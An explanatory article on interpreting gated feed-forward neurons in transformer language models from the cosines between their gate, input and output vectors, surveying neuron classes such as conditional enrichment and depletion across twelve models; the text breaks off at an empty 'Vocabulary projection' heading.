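# Interpreting gated feed-forward neurons in transformers from their gate, input and output vectors

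## What a gated neuron computes

A gated neuron is one hidden unit in the feed-forward layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It is defined by three vectors. The gate vector and the input vector determine how strongly the neuron responds to the model's current state. The neuron then scales the third, the output vector, by this response and adds the result to the state. Interpretability researchers try to explain in ordinary terms what the parts of a trained network do, and they would like to have a short description of each neuron. They have mostly based these descriptions either on the texts that produce the neuron's strongest responses or on the words that its output vector promotes. Both methods come from work on an older kind of neuron, in which a single vector determines the response. They can mislead when applied to a gated neuron,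 because its three vectors may correspond to different concepts and its response can be negative as well as positive.

### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the transformer holds one long vector, called the residual stream, which it updates layer by layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information to each other through it. It starts as the token's embedding, a vector that the model has learned for that token. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map and adds the result of its computation, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the stream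 into one score per token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the probabilities for the next token. Attention layers carry information from one token's stream to another's, while feed-forward layers (often called MLP layers) work on each token's stream separately.

The individual entries of this vector carry no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the stream, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model's behavior would be unchanged. Researchers therefore look for concepts in directions and use a dot product to measure how much of a direction the stream contains. If a direction v stands for "the next token is probably *review*", a large positive dot product with v means that the stream carries that prediction.

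Before each feed-forward layer, the model normalises the stream, mainly by rescaling the vector to a standard length. The normalisation usually also multiplies each entry by a learned constant, but researchers can fold these constants into the reading vectors. Let x be the normalised vector. Its length hardly varies, so a dot product w·x depends on the length of w, which is fixed after training, and the angle between w and x. Lengthening the stream vector without changing its direction therefore doesn't change w·x.

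### The older neuron: one direction in, one direction out

The original transformer's feed-forward layer has two weight matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. For a single neuron, leaving out constant bias terms (many models have none), the layer adds this to the residual stream:

max(0, w_in·x) × w_out

The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. When x has a positive dot product with w_in, the neuron adds w_out in proportion to that dot product. Otherwise it adds nothing. The neuron therefore never subtracts w_out, and we can describe it with one condition and one effect.

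Later models replaced ReLU with smoother functions. Swish, called SiLU in some papers, is defined as Swish(z) = z·σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. GELU(z) = z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Both functions resemble ReLU with the corner rounded off. They also go slightly below zero for negative arguments, which matters little for an ungated neuron but more for a gated one, where a second factor multiplies the result.

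### Adding the gate

A gated neuron has a second reading vector, and it multiplies the two readings together:

Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_in·x) × w_out

The first dot product is the gate value, x_gate, which passes through the Swish nonlinearity. The second is the input value, x_in, which is used unchanged. The neuron's activation is Swish(x_gate) × x_in. The neuron multiplies w_out by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

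Gates are much older than transformers. In the 1990s, recurrent networks called long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) multiplied signals by learned factors between 0 and 1 to control what passed through. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (Dauphin, Fan and colleagues, 2016) simplified this into the gated linear unit (GLU), which multiplies one linear function of the input by the sigmoid of another. The first factor is left linear to make training easier. In the LSTM-style alternative, it goes through tanh, which flattens out at both ends, so every term of the gradient contains the slope of a flattening function and the training signal fades over many layers. With a linear first factor, one term of the gradient has no such slope, so the signal passes through wherever the gate is open. In the paper's experiments, the GLU trained faster and reached a lower error than the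 tanh version. Modern gated neurons also leave this factor linear, so their input value can take any size and either sign.

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, put the unit in the transformer's feed-forward layer and replaced the sigmoid with other functions. A gated layer needs three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the number of hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count the same. Shazeer trained each model to fill in deleted spans of text. The table gives the error on held-out text after full training (lower is better), where g is the gate value and i is the input value.

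| Layer | Activation of one neuron | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ungated | max(0, i) | 1.677 |
| GELU, ungated | GELU(i) | 1.679 |
| Swish, ungated | Swish(i) | 1.683 |
| GLU | σ(g) × i | 1.663 |
| Bilinear | g × i | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | max(0, g) × i | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | Swish(g) × i | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | GELU(g) × i | 1.633 |

Every gated layer beat every ungated one. The gap between SwiGLU and GEGLU is too small to be meaningful, since repeated shorter runs of the same design differed by about that much or more. The bilinear layer applies no nonlinear function to either reading and only multiplies the two, yet it gets about two thirds of the improvement from ReLU to GEGLU. Most of the benefit in this experiment therefore seems to come from the multiplication. In a later comparison of many proposed changes to the transformer, *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations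 and Applications?* (2021), SwiGLU and GEGLU were again well ahead of the ungated functions, with final losses of 1.806 and 1.807 against 1.863 to 1.865 for ReLU, GELU and Swish.

Why gating helps is less clear. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence", and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood. Engineers adopted the gate because it lowered the loss. They did not design the gate vector to specify a condition or the input vector to carry content, so researchers have to check whether a particular neuron works that way.

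The word "gate" fits the 2016 version better than the current ones. A sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so it lets through a fraction of the input value and can never reverse its sign. Swish has no upper limit, so it can also amplify the input value. For example, a gate value of 10 multiplies the input value by almost 10.

SwiGLU is the most widely adopted variant in modern language models, according to *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which names Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral as examples. Of the twelve models examined in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025), the Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi models have SwiGLU layers, while Google's Gemma models have GEGLU (often spelled GeGLU). OLMo-7B, an open model often used in this research because its training data is public, has 352,256 SwiGLU neurons, or 11,008 in each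 of its 32 layers. Its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so each neuron's gate, input and output vectors together contain 12,288 learned numbers.

### One neuron, many names

Papers use different names for the three vectors, and the same letter sometimes means different things in different papers. Dauphin and colleagues used W for the linear reading and V for the gate, while Shazeer did the reverse. Similarly, W_in in an ungated layer is the matrix whose output goes through the nonlinearity, but in a gated layer W_gate has that role and W_in is the linear matrix.

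Model code generally calls the projections "gate", "up" and "down", as does *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024). Many interpretability researchers instead use TransformerLens, an open-source library that exposes a model's internal values at named points, called hooks. The correspondence below follows the documentation for the library's *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.gated_mlp* module.

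| Vector | In model code | Library matrix | Value at that point | Older hook name | Newer hook name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate, w_gate | `gate_proj` | `W_gate` | gate value, x_gate | `hook_pre` | `gate.hook_out` |
| Input or "up", w_in | `up_proj` | `W_in` | input value, x_in | `hook_pre_linear` | `in.hook_out` |
| Output or "down", w_out | `down_proj` | `W_out` | activation | `hook_post` | `out.hook_in` |

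In the last row, `hook_post` holds the activation, a single number per neuron, before the multiplication by w_out. The two sets of hook names belong to two generations of the library. According to TransformerLens' *The Hook System*, the newer generation accepts the older names only in a compatibility mode. In a gated layer, the three inner hooks also fire only in that mode with processed weights switched on.

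### Four sign combinations

The gate value and the input value can each be positive or negative, which gives four cases. For example, a neuron's gate value might be 2 or −1, and its input value 3 or −3. Swish(2) is 2/(1 + e^−2), or about 1.76, and Swish(−1) is −1/(1 + e), or about −0.27.

| Gate value | Input value | Swish(gate value) | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
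| 2 | 3 | 1.76 | 5.28 | adds 5.28 × w_out |
| 2 | −3 | 1.76 | −5.28 | subtracts 5.28 × w_out |
| −1 | 3 | −0.27 | −0.81 | subtracts 0.81 × w_out |
| −1 | −3 | −0.27 | 0.81 | adds 0.81 × w_out |

When the gate value is positive, the sign of the input value determines whether the neuron adds a multiple of w_out to the stream or subtracts one, and it can do either equally strongly. An ungated ReLU neuron can't produce the second row, because its activation is never negative. In the lower two rows the gate value is mildly negative, which reverses the sign, so the neuron subtracts a small multiple of w_out when the input value is positive and adds one when it is negative. With ReLU instead of Swish, both of these activations would be zero.

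The reversed signal comes from the dip in the two curves.

| Gate value | −6 | −4 | −2 | −1.28 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swish | −0.01 | −0.07 | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.27 | 0 | 0.73 | 1.76 | 3.93 |
| GELU | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.84 | 1.95 | 4.00 |

As z decreases from zero, Swish falls to a minimum of about −0.28 near z = −1.28, then rises back towards zero. It rises because Swish is z·σ(z), and σ(z) shrinks exponentially while the magnitude of z grows only linearly. GELU has a shallower minimum, about −0.17 near z = −0.75, and returns to zero sooner. A strongly negative gate value therefore shuts the neuron off, while a mildly negative one lets through a small activation with its sign reversed. In a GEGLU model, the lower two activations in the example would be about −0.48 and 0.48.

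The size of the reversed signal depends on the input value, because the dip limits only the first factor. Even at a gate value of −1.28, where the dip is deepest, the activation is only 28% of the input value in size, but an input value of −20 would still give an activation of 5.57, larger than any in the table of four cases. Interpretability researchers have often treated Swish and GELU as ReLU for practical purposes, but *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which describes a tool that sorts example texts by sign, reports an OLMo-7B neuron whose most readable examples fall in the case where both values are negative.

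A positive activation can come from two positive readings or two negative ones, so its sign does not show which occurred. The sign also means little without the output vector. Reversing both w_in and w_out changes the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's behaviour the same, because the two minus signs cancel. Similarly, doubling w_in and halving w_out doubles the activation and changes nothing else. Changes to the gate vector cannot be offset this way, because Swish treats positive and negative values differently. In a bilinear layer, which has no nonlinearity, the gate and input are interchangeable, since g × i is the same as i × g. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* uses this simpler structure to analyse such layers from their weights alone.

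### Why look at single neurons

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) defines a layer as having a privileged basis when something in the architecture makes its individual axes special, such as a function that acts on each unit separately. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so there is little reason to study one of its entries alone, but the hidden units of a feed-forward layer do have one. In a gated layer, the multiplication also makes the axes special, because each neuron's gate value multiplies only that neuron's input value.

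A small example shows why we cannot rotate the hidden units freely. Suppose two neurons have gate factors (after Swish) of 2 and 0, and input values of 3 and 3. Their activations are 6 and 0. Rotating both pairs by 45 degrees before multiplying gives gate factors of 1.41 and 1.41, input values of 0 and 4.24, and products of 0 and 6. Rotating the original activations would have given 4.24 and 4.24. Because the rotation mixes the neurons, the layer computes something different, and no change to the output matrix can correct this for all inputs. Reordering the neurons or rescaling them as described above does not cause this problem.

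The layer's output also separates cleanly into a sum with one term per neuron, each term being an activation times a fixed vector. When Liu and colleagues kept only the 30% of neurons with the largest activations at each token, perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tested. This means that a minority of neurons supplies most of what matters in the layer's output at any one token.

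Even so, some neurons, called polysemantic neurons, appear to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Superposition is the leading hypothesis about why this happens. A network may represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions, which causes little interference as long as few of the concepts occur together. Each concept would then be spread over many neurons, each of which also helps represent many other concepts.

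Researchers usually respond to neurons with several meanings by training a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rebuilds a model's activations from a large set of learned features, only a few of which may be active at once. They hope that each feature has a single meaning, but they are then studying an approximation of the model. Researchers dispute whether neurons need this treatment. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as the learned features, and Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic examples.

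### Three questions about one neuron

In an ungated ReLU neuron, w_in determines when the neuron activates and how strongly, and w_out determines what it writes. The sign of the activation is always positive. In a gated neuron, when the neuron activates depends mostly on the gate value, though an input value near zero also keeps it inactive. The sign and strength of the activation depend on both the gate value and the input value, and what the neuron writes depends on w_out and that sign.

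*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token *John* when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate the neuron does not mention *John*. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds a negative multiple of its output vector. It therefore promotes the tokens that this vector disfavours and suppresses the ones it favours.

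## Comparing the directions of the three vectors

The angles between a neuron's three vectors show whether the neuron writes to a direction that it also reads. When its gate is open, the neuron strengthens something already present in the residual stream if its output vector points the same way as its input vector, and weakens it if the output vector points the opposite way. If the output vector points in an unrelated direction, the neuron turns one kind of information into another. Researchers express the angle as a cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite.

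This comparison needs no example texts and very little computation. Gerstner and Schütze calculated all three cosines for every neuron of a model in less than a minute on one graphics card. The stored weights need some preparation first, though, because some signs are arbitrary and the reading vectors are not yet in the same coordinates as the output vector.

### Preparing the weights

Multiplying w_in by a positive factor and dividing w_out by the same factor leaves a neuron's behaviour unchanged, and so does reversing both vectors. The rescaling has no effect on cosines, which ignore length. The reversal preserves cos(in, out) but flips the signs of cos(gate, in) and cos(gate, out). Because these two signs always flip together, only their product is meaningful.

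With a Swish or GELU gate, no fixed change to w_in or w_out can compensate for rescaling or reversing w_gate. For example, doubling w_gate turns a gate value of 2 into 4, which more than doubles the Swish gate factor, from 1.76 to 3.93, and the ratio is different at other gate values. Reversing w_gate changes the activation by −g × i, where g is the gate value and i the input value, because Swish(−g) = Swish(g) − g. GELU obeys the same identity. With a ReLU gate, w_gate can be rescaled, since max(0, cg) = c × max(0, g) for positive c, but it can't be reversed.

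A researcher can remove the remaining ambiguity by reversing both w_in and w_out in every neuron where cos(gate, in) is negative. In OLMo-7B, for example, neuron 30.10972 (number 10,972 in layer 30, counting both from zero) has a gate-input cosine of −0.45, a gate-output cosine of 0.58 and an input-output cosine of −0.42. The reversal changes the first two to 0.45 and −0.58 and leaves the third at −0.42. The rough justification for this convention is that if the gate and input vectors are similar, a token that opens the gate will tend to have a positive input value too, so the neuron's usual activation should be positive. Gerstner and Schütze used the same reasoning to guess whether a neuron usually promotes or suppresses its output tokens, but they did not consider the guess very trustworthy.

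Choosing a neuron's sign from its gate-input cosine is least reliable when the gate and input vectors are almost perpendicular. One example neuron has a cosine of −0.03, which is too close to zero to be a good basis for the choice. In these cases it seems better to run the model on some text and choose the sign that makes most of the neuron's strong activations positive. Neither convention changes the neuron's behaviour, but they determine which examples count as "positive", so anyone comparing descriptions from two sources needs to know which convention each one follows.

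The coordinates need attention as well. A neuron adds its output vector directly to the residual stream, but its reading vectors meet the stream only after normalisation. In most current models this step is RMSNorm, which only rescales the stream and applies the learned constants, or gains. Write ĥ for the rescaled stream vector, γ for the vector of gains and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication. Then

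w · (γ ⊙ ĥ) = (γ ⊙ w) · ĥ

so multiplying both reading vectors by γ and setting the gain to 1 changes nothing in the model. The angles do change. Suppose the stream had two dimensions, with gains (2, 0.5), an input vector of (1, 1) and an output vector of (1, −1). The stored vectors are perpendicular. After folding, the input vector is (2, 0.5) and its cosine with the output vector is 0.51. The neuron in fact writes partly along the direction it reads, and the stored weights hide this. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the stream's entries. To account for that, one subtracts from each folded reading vector the mean of its own entries.

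Some models need a further correction on the output side. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) lists the vectors that neurons write in several gated models. In Gemma-2-9b-it, this vector is w_out multiplied by a second gain, because Gemma-2 normalises the feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the stream. That normalisation also divides the whole output by its size, which rescales all neurons' contributions equally without changing their directions. It is easy to fold in the wrong gain because the names differ between models. The normalisation that feeds the layer is called "post-attention" in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but "pre-feedforward" in Gemma-2-9b-it.

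### What counts as a large cosine

Two random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that one of them lies along the first axis, their cosine is the first entry of the other vector, once that vector is scaled to length 1. The squares of its d entries sum to 1 and the entries all have the same distribution, so each square is 1/d on average. The cosine therefore has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. OLMo-7B's stream has 4,096 dimensions, so the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016. Among a million random pairs, roughly as many as the model's neurons contain, the largest cosine would be about 0.08.

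Trained weights are not random in this sense. They may use some directions of the stream much more than others, and vectors confined mostly to 100 directions would have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.1, whatever the stream's full dimension. The vectors can also share a component. If every input and output vector in a layer had a cosine of 0.3 with the same direction, unrelated pairs would have an average cosine of about 0.09, nearly six times the standard deviation for random vectors. A median cosine of 0.1 across a layer might therefore be unremarkable, though a cosine of 0.7 would still be remarkable under either condition.

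The cosines between input and output vectors can be compared with a shuffled baseline, in which each input vector is paired with the output vector of another neuron in the same layer. Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026), in *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, built a test on this idea. They calculated how a feed-forward layer's output changes when its input changes slightly, and measured how symmetric this response is. The response is more symmetric when neurons' output vectors point along or against their input vectors. In each trained model, the real pairing scored higher than all 999 random re-pairings, while in untrained models it fell within their range. Shuffling doesn't change either set of vectors, so the difference must come from how they are paired.

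In the same measurement, only about a third of the symmetry in the models' middle layers came from neurons writing along or against their own reading directions. The rest came from pairs of neurons that each read what the other writes, which a single neuron's cosine does not capture.

*Weakening neurons* (2026), by Gerstner and three co-authors, is a follow-up to the survey of twelve models. According to Oh and colleagues, it ignores the arbitrary sign of the gate and sorts neurons into strengthening and weakening ones, using mismatched pairs as the baseline. Gerstner and Schütze also adopted a weight-preprocessing step from that line of work for GLUScope, their example-text tool. The first version of the survey lacks this step, so its cosines may differ somewhat from those calculated later.

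### Six classes of neuron

The sign of cos(in, out) determines whether a neuron strengthens or weakens its own input reading. Suppose we could take the input reading again just after the neuron has written to the stream. Leaving aside the effect of normalisation, the new input value would be

i × [1 + Swish(g) × (w_in · w_out)]

When the gate is open, Swish(g) is positive. If w_in · w_out is also positive, the bracket exceeds 1 and the reading moves further from zero, whatever its sign. If w_in · w_out is negative, the reading moves closer to zero, at least when the change is too small to push it past zero.

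The gate reading, by contrast, changes by Swish(g) × i × (w_gate · w_out). The sign of this change depends on the input value i, so the same neuron can raise the gate reading on one token and lower it on another.

Gerstner and Schütze base their six classes on this difference. They treat two vectors as similar when the absolute value of their cosine is at least 0.5, which means the lines through the vectors meet at an angle of 60 degrees or less.

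| Class | Size of cos(gate, out) | cos(in, out) | Effect when the gate is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | 0.5 or more | 0.5 or more | strengthens a direction that both vectors read |
| Conditional enrichment | below 0.5 | 0.5 or more | strengthens the input direction if a separate condition holds |
| Depletion | 0.5 or more | −0.5 or less | weakens a direction that both vectors read |
| Conditional depletion | below 0.5 | −0.5 or less | weakens the input direction if a separate condition holds |
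| Proportional change | 0.5 or more | between −0.5 and 0.5 | raises or lowers the gate direction, depending on the input value |
| Orthogonal output | below 0.5 | between −0.5 and 0.5 | writes a direction that neither vector reads |

Their illustration uses two perpendicular directions in the stream, one for "the next token is probably *review*" and the other for "a verb is expected here". The table below gives numbers for this example. R is the *review* direction, V is the verb direction and T is a third direction, all with length 1. The last three columns show what the neuron adds to the stream for different readings of R and V.

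| Class | Gate, input, output | R = 2, V = 2 | R = −2, V = 2 | R = 2, V = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | R, R, R | +3.52 R | +0.48 R | +3.52 R |
| Conditional enrichment | V, R, R | +3.52 R | −3.52 R | −0.48 R |
| Depletion | R, R, −R | −3.52 R | −0.48 R | −3.52 R |
| Conditional depletion | V, R, −R | −3.52 R | +3.52 R | +0.48 R |
| Proportional change | R, V, R | +3.52 R | −0.48 R | −3.52 R |
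| Orthogonal output | R, V, T | +3.52 T | −0.48 T | −3.52 T |

The conditional enrichment neuron strengthens the *review* reading when a verb is expected. If the stream already makes *review* less likely, with R at −2, the neuron makes R more negative. "Enrichment" thus means moving a reading away from zero, which can make a word less likely. The entries of 0.48 come from slightly closed gates, where each neuron does the reverse of what its class name suggests. For example, when R is −2, the enrichment neuron adds a little *review*, which brings the reading closer to zero.

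In the idealised cases, the gate and input vectors lie along the same line for enrichment and depletion, and are perpendicular for the conditional classes and proportional change. A neuron is an "atypical" member of its class when the absolute value of cos(gate, in) is on the opposite side of 0.5 from the idealised value. For instance, an atypical enrichment neuron has gate and input vectors that are not very similar to each other, and an output vector that lies between them and is similar to both.

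Geometry limits how far such an output vector can lean both ways. If w_gate and w_in are exactly perpendicular, they act as two axes of the space, and the squares of a unit vector's coordinates along any set of axes cannot sum to more than 1. So

cos²(gate, out) + cos²(in, out) ≤ 1

When a neuron's gate and input vectors are perpendicular, the squares of their cosines with the output vector add up to at most 1. For example, if the output vector has a cosine of 0.8 with the input vector, its cosine with the gate vector must be between −0.6 and 0.6. If the two cosines are equal, neither can exceed about 0.71. On a plot with one cosine on each axis, these neurons all lie within a circle of radius 1. For gate and input vectors at any angle, the cosines a, b and c between the three pairs of vectors satisfy 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c² ≥ 0, which reduces to the simpler rule when the gate-input cosine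 is zero.

The cut-off of 0.5 is a matter of convenience, and Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that the line between conditional and unconditional classes is somewhat arbitrary. One of their conditional depletion neurons has a gate-output cosine of −0.4992 and a gate-input cosine of 0.4988, so a cut-off of 0.49 would make it a plain depletion neuron. The class names can also suggest that the input and output vectors are more closely aligned than they are. At a cosine of 0.5, only a quarter of the output vector's squared length lies along the input vector, and even at 0.8 more than a third is orthogonal to it. An enrichment neuron may therefore still write mostly new information.

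### The pattern across twelve models

Most neurons in Llama-3.2-3B have outputs orthogonal to the directions they read, but about 25% write to one of those directions. The share reaches 50% in some early-middle layers, from layer 7 to layer 11. More than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. Random vectors would produce practically no cosines above 0.5, so a result this large doesn't depend on a careful choice of baseline.

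In OLMo-7B, the proportion is higher still, at 45%.

| Class in OLMo-7B | Typical neurons | Atypical neurons | Share of all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | none defined | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | 121,673 | 674 | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | 23,814 | 128 | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,439 | 44 | 3.5% |
| Depletion | 243 | 604 | 0.2% |
| Enrichment | 24 | 236 | 0.1% |

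Enrichment and depletion neurons are rare, and most of them are atypical, because the gate and input vectors are nearly perpendicular in most neurons throughout the survey. The two vectors respond to separate directions in the stream, which allows the gate to act as a condition on the input. Perpendicular vectors can still relate to a single concept, which Gerstner and Schütze call double checking.

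The balance between strengthening and weakening shifts with depth. In all twelve models, conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers, where the median of cos(in, out) is highest. The median falls below zero in later layers, so more than half of the neurons there have output vectors that point at least slightly against their input vectors. The last few layers also contain most of the plain depletion neurons. In Llama-3.2-3B, these form a separate cluster in the final three layers (25 to 27).

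Individual models differ from this pattern, especially in the first layer. In one of the Yi models, 68% of the neurons in layer 0 are conditional enrichment neurons. There are then almost none until layers 11 to 17, where they make up about a quarter of each layer. The OLMo models also have many conditional enrichment neurons from the first layer on, and they have more conditional depletion neurons than most models. In OLMo-1B, conditional depletion peaks in layer 9 of 16, at 1,418 of 8,192 neurons (17%).

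The plots of individual neurons show no natural gap at the cut-off. Many orthogonal-output neurons belong to clusters centred above or below the point where both cosines are zero, so they slightly strengthen or weaken their input. They would gather around that point if they wrote to directions unrelated to what they read. Cosines close to 1 or −1 are also rare. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that neurons rarely just amplify what they read and usually add something new but related, as when a neuron that reads *Ireland* promotes *Dublin*.

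Gerstner and Schütze later compared the cosines with the neurons' behaviour on 20 million tokens of OLMo-7B's training data. They report a strong negative correlation between cos(in, out) and how often a neuron's gate value is positive, so weakening neurons tend to have positive gate values more often than strengthening ones. The number of weakening neurons therefore probably understates how much weakening happens at a typical token.

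### Ungated models show a different order

In 2021, well before anyone surveyed gated models, Elhage and colleagues mentioned that some feed-forward neurons have strongly opposed input and output weights. They suggested that these neurons might delete information from the residual stream to free up space.

Kearney (2023), in *Understanding Concept Representations and their Transformations in Transformer Models*, compared every output vector with every reading vector in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-J, two ungated models, to find out which neurons pass information to each other. In most layers, the closest matches were with reading vectors in the same layer, and often with the neuron's own. Kearney had expected neurons to write mainly to directions that the next few layers read. Kearney called the neurons that write against their own reading direction "erase" neurons and those that write along it "preserve"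 neurons, and proposed that they exist because the residual stream has limited room, so the model has to clear out information it no longer needs and protect the rest from interference.

To test this, Kearney took a few neurons of each kind from layer 1 of GPT-2 and tracked them on a standard collection of English texts. Adding an erase neuron's output narrowed the spread of readings along its direction and moved them closer to zero. Removing the neuron made the layer's total output along that direction correlate much more strongly with the original reading. Removing a preserve neuron made the correlation vanish or turn negative. This is good evidence that one neuron can dominate its layer's effect on a particular direction. But part of the result is built in, because such a neuron's output depends on that reading and lies along the same line. Kearney did not measure whether removing the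 neurons changed the model's predictions.

In GPT-2 these weakening neurons appear mostly in the earlier layers, the reverse of the order in gated models. This finding comes from *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), which mainly classifies neurons by what they write, for example as prediction neurons that make a small set of tokens more likely or suppression neurons that make such a set less likely. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024) describes similar neurons in the early layers of OPT, a family of ungated ReLU models. These neurons detect specific tokens and then suppress them. Voita and colleagues identified them from activations, so some might not count as depletion neurons by their weights.

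Oh and colleagues found an even stronger tendency for neurons to write against what they read in ungated GELU models that they trained themselves. In their 405-million-parameter model, 83% of neurons do this, compared with half before training. Among the sixteen neurons in each layer with the strongest coupling in either direction, the share is 98.5%. In their models of four to twelve layers, strengthening neurons are almost absent from the early layers and make up between a quarter and a half of the neurons in later layers. These models were trained on recent web text, so outdated training data is unlikely to explain the difference from gated models. They also encode word positions in the same way as Llama. The gate is a plausible cause, but the models also differ from gated ones in size and normalisation, and only a comparison of models that are identical apart from the gate could settle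 the question.

We might also expect gated neurons to differ from ungated ones, because only a gated neuron can use one vector as a condition and another for the measurement.

For both kinds, frequent activation is associated with opposed reading and output vectors. According to Oh and colleagues, the earlier work on GPT-2 and the Pythia models found that most neurons that are active very often have nearly opposed reading and output vectors, but did not explain why. In OLMo-7B, open gates are similarly correlated with negative cosines.

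Experiments during training give some evidence about how the pairing arises. Oh and colleagues interrupted training, shuffled the output vectors among the neurons of each layer and then continued. The output vectors gradually turned towards the ones their new neurons would otherwise have had, while the reading vectors hardly moved. The loss recovered long before the output vectors did, so this assignment of output vectors to neurons is not the only one that works. The opposed sign appears within the first few percent of training, before the coupling has grown strong, and doesn't form when the words in the training text are in random order.

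### When weights and behaviour disagree

A cosine between stored vectors describes what a gated neuron does when its gate is open. For many neurons that is the exception. The effect of a small change in the stream on the activation is

Swish(g) × w_in + i × Swish′(g) × w_gate

where Swish′ is the slope of the Swish curve. The first term points along w_in only while Swish(g) is positive. Suppose a neuron's gate factor is 2 on 5% of tokens and −0.2 on the other 95%. Its average is then 0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 0.2, or −0.09. Averaged over all tokens, the neuron responds to its input direction with the opposite sign. If cos(in, out) is positive, its weights place it among the strengthening neurons, but its average effect is to weaken.

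Oh and colleagues use this averaged response, taken over a sample of text, in place of the stored reading vector. The two methods agree on the sign for 96% to 99% of neurons in their small and medium ungated models, but they disagree in the first layers of OLMo-1B, which is gated. Judged by their weights, these neurons appear to strengthen what they read, but the averaged response shows them pushing against it. This matters for the survey, which found unusually many conditional enrichment neurons in the early layers of the OLMo models. The correlation in OLMo-7B fits this account, since the gates of strengthening neurons there are open less often, so these neurons spend more time on the reversed side.

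The methods also differ on OLMo-1B's last layer. Gerstner and Schütze found that final layers tend towards depletion. By the averaged measure, the sixteen most strongly coupled neurons in that layer strengthen what they read, although the most strongly coupled neurons in other layers mostly weaken it. These findings don't necessarily contradict each other, because sixteen neurons out of 8,192 could be unlike the rest.

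The stored vectors are the better starting point for explaining a neuron's large activations, because the gate is usually open when activations are large. The averaged response is a better guide to what a whole layer does to the residual stream on ordinary text. Both are worth calculating for neurons whose gates are mostly slightly negative.

### A possible link to stages of inference

The shift from strengthening to weakening resembles the stages of processing that Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark describe in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024). During "feature engineering", in the early-middle layers, the model builds a richer representation of its input. During "residual sharpening", in the final layers, it removes information that it does not need for the next token. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons do much of the feature engineering and depletion neurons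 do much of the residual sharpening.

The idea of enrichment also draws on work about factual recall. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Geva, Bastings and colleagues found that early-middle feed-forward layers add related attributes to the representation of a sentence's subject, and that attention later selects the one the sentence needs. Neurons that write something similar but not identical to what they read could add these attributes. In layer 4 of OLMo-7B, for instance, one conditional enrichment neuron activates on *Egypt* and promotes the ending *ian*.

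The argument so far rests on the neurons being in the right layers, but those layers also contain many other kinds of neuron. Gerstner and Schütze did not switch any neurons off in the first version of the survey, and named ablation experiments as their next step. A convincing test would remove the conditional enrichment neurons from the early-middle layers and check whether factual recall drops more than it does after removing the same number of other neurons with similar activity. The closest intervention so far was in ungated models, where Oh and colleagues reversed the output vectors of the weakening neurons and found that predictions shifted towards common tokens. The direction in which these neurons write therefore affects the output, but Oh and colleagues do not explain why training settles on that direction.

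## Reading the concept in each vector

The cosines show how a neuron's three vectors relate to one another, but not which concepts they represent. A neuron that strengthens *review* and one that strengthens a French verb ending could have identical cosines. To interpret a vector, researchers compare it with the vector for each token in the model's vocabulary, because they already know what those vectors mean. The comparison takes one matrix multiplication and no example texts. For many neurons, though, the list of closest tokens is incoherent, because the vector mixes several concepts or because later layers change the effect of what the neuron writes. The ROTATE method splits mixed vectors into simpler parts, and Anthropic's J-lens accounts for the effect of later layers.

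### Vocabulary projection

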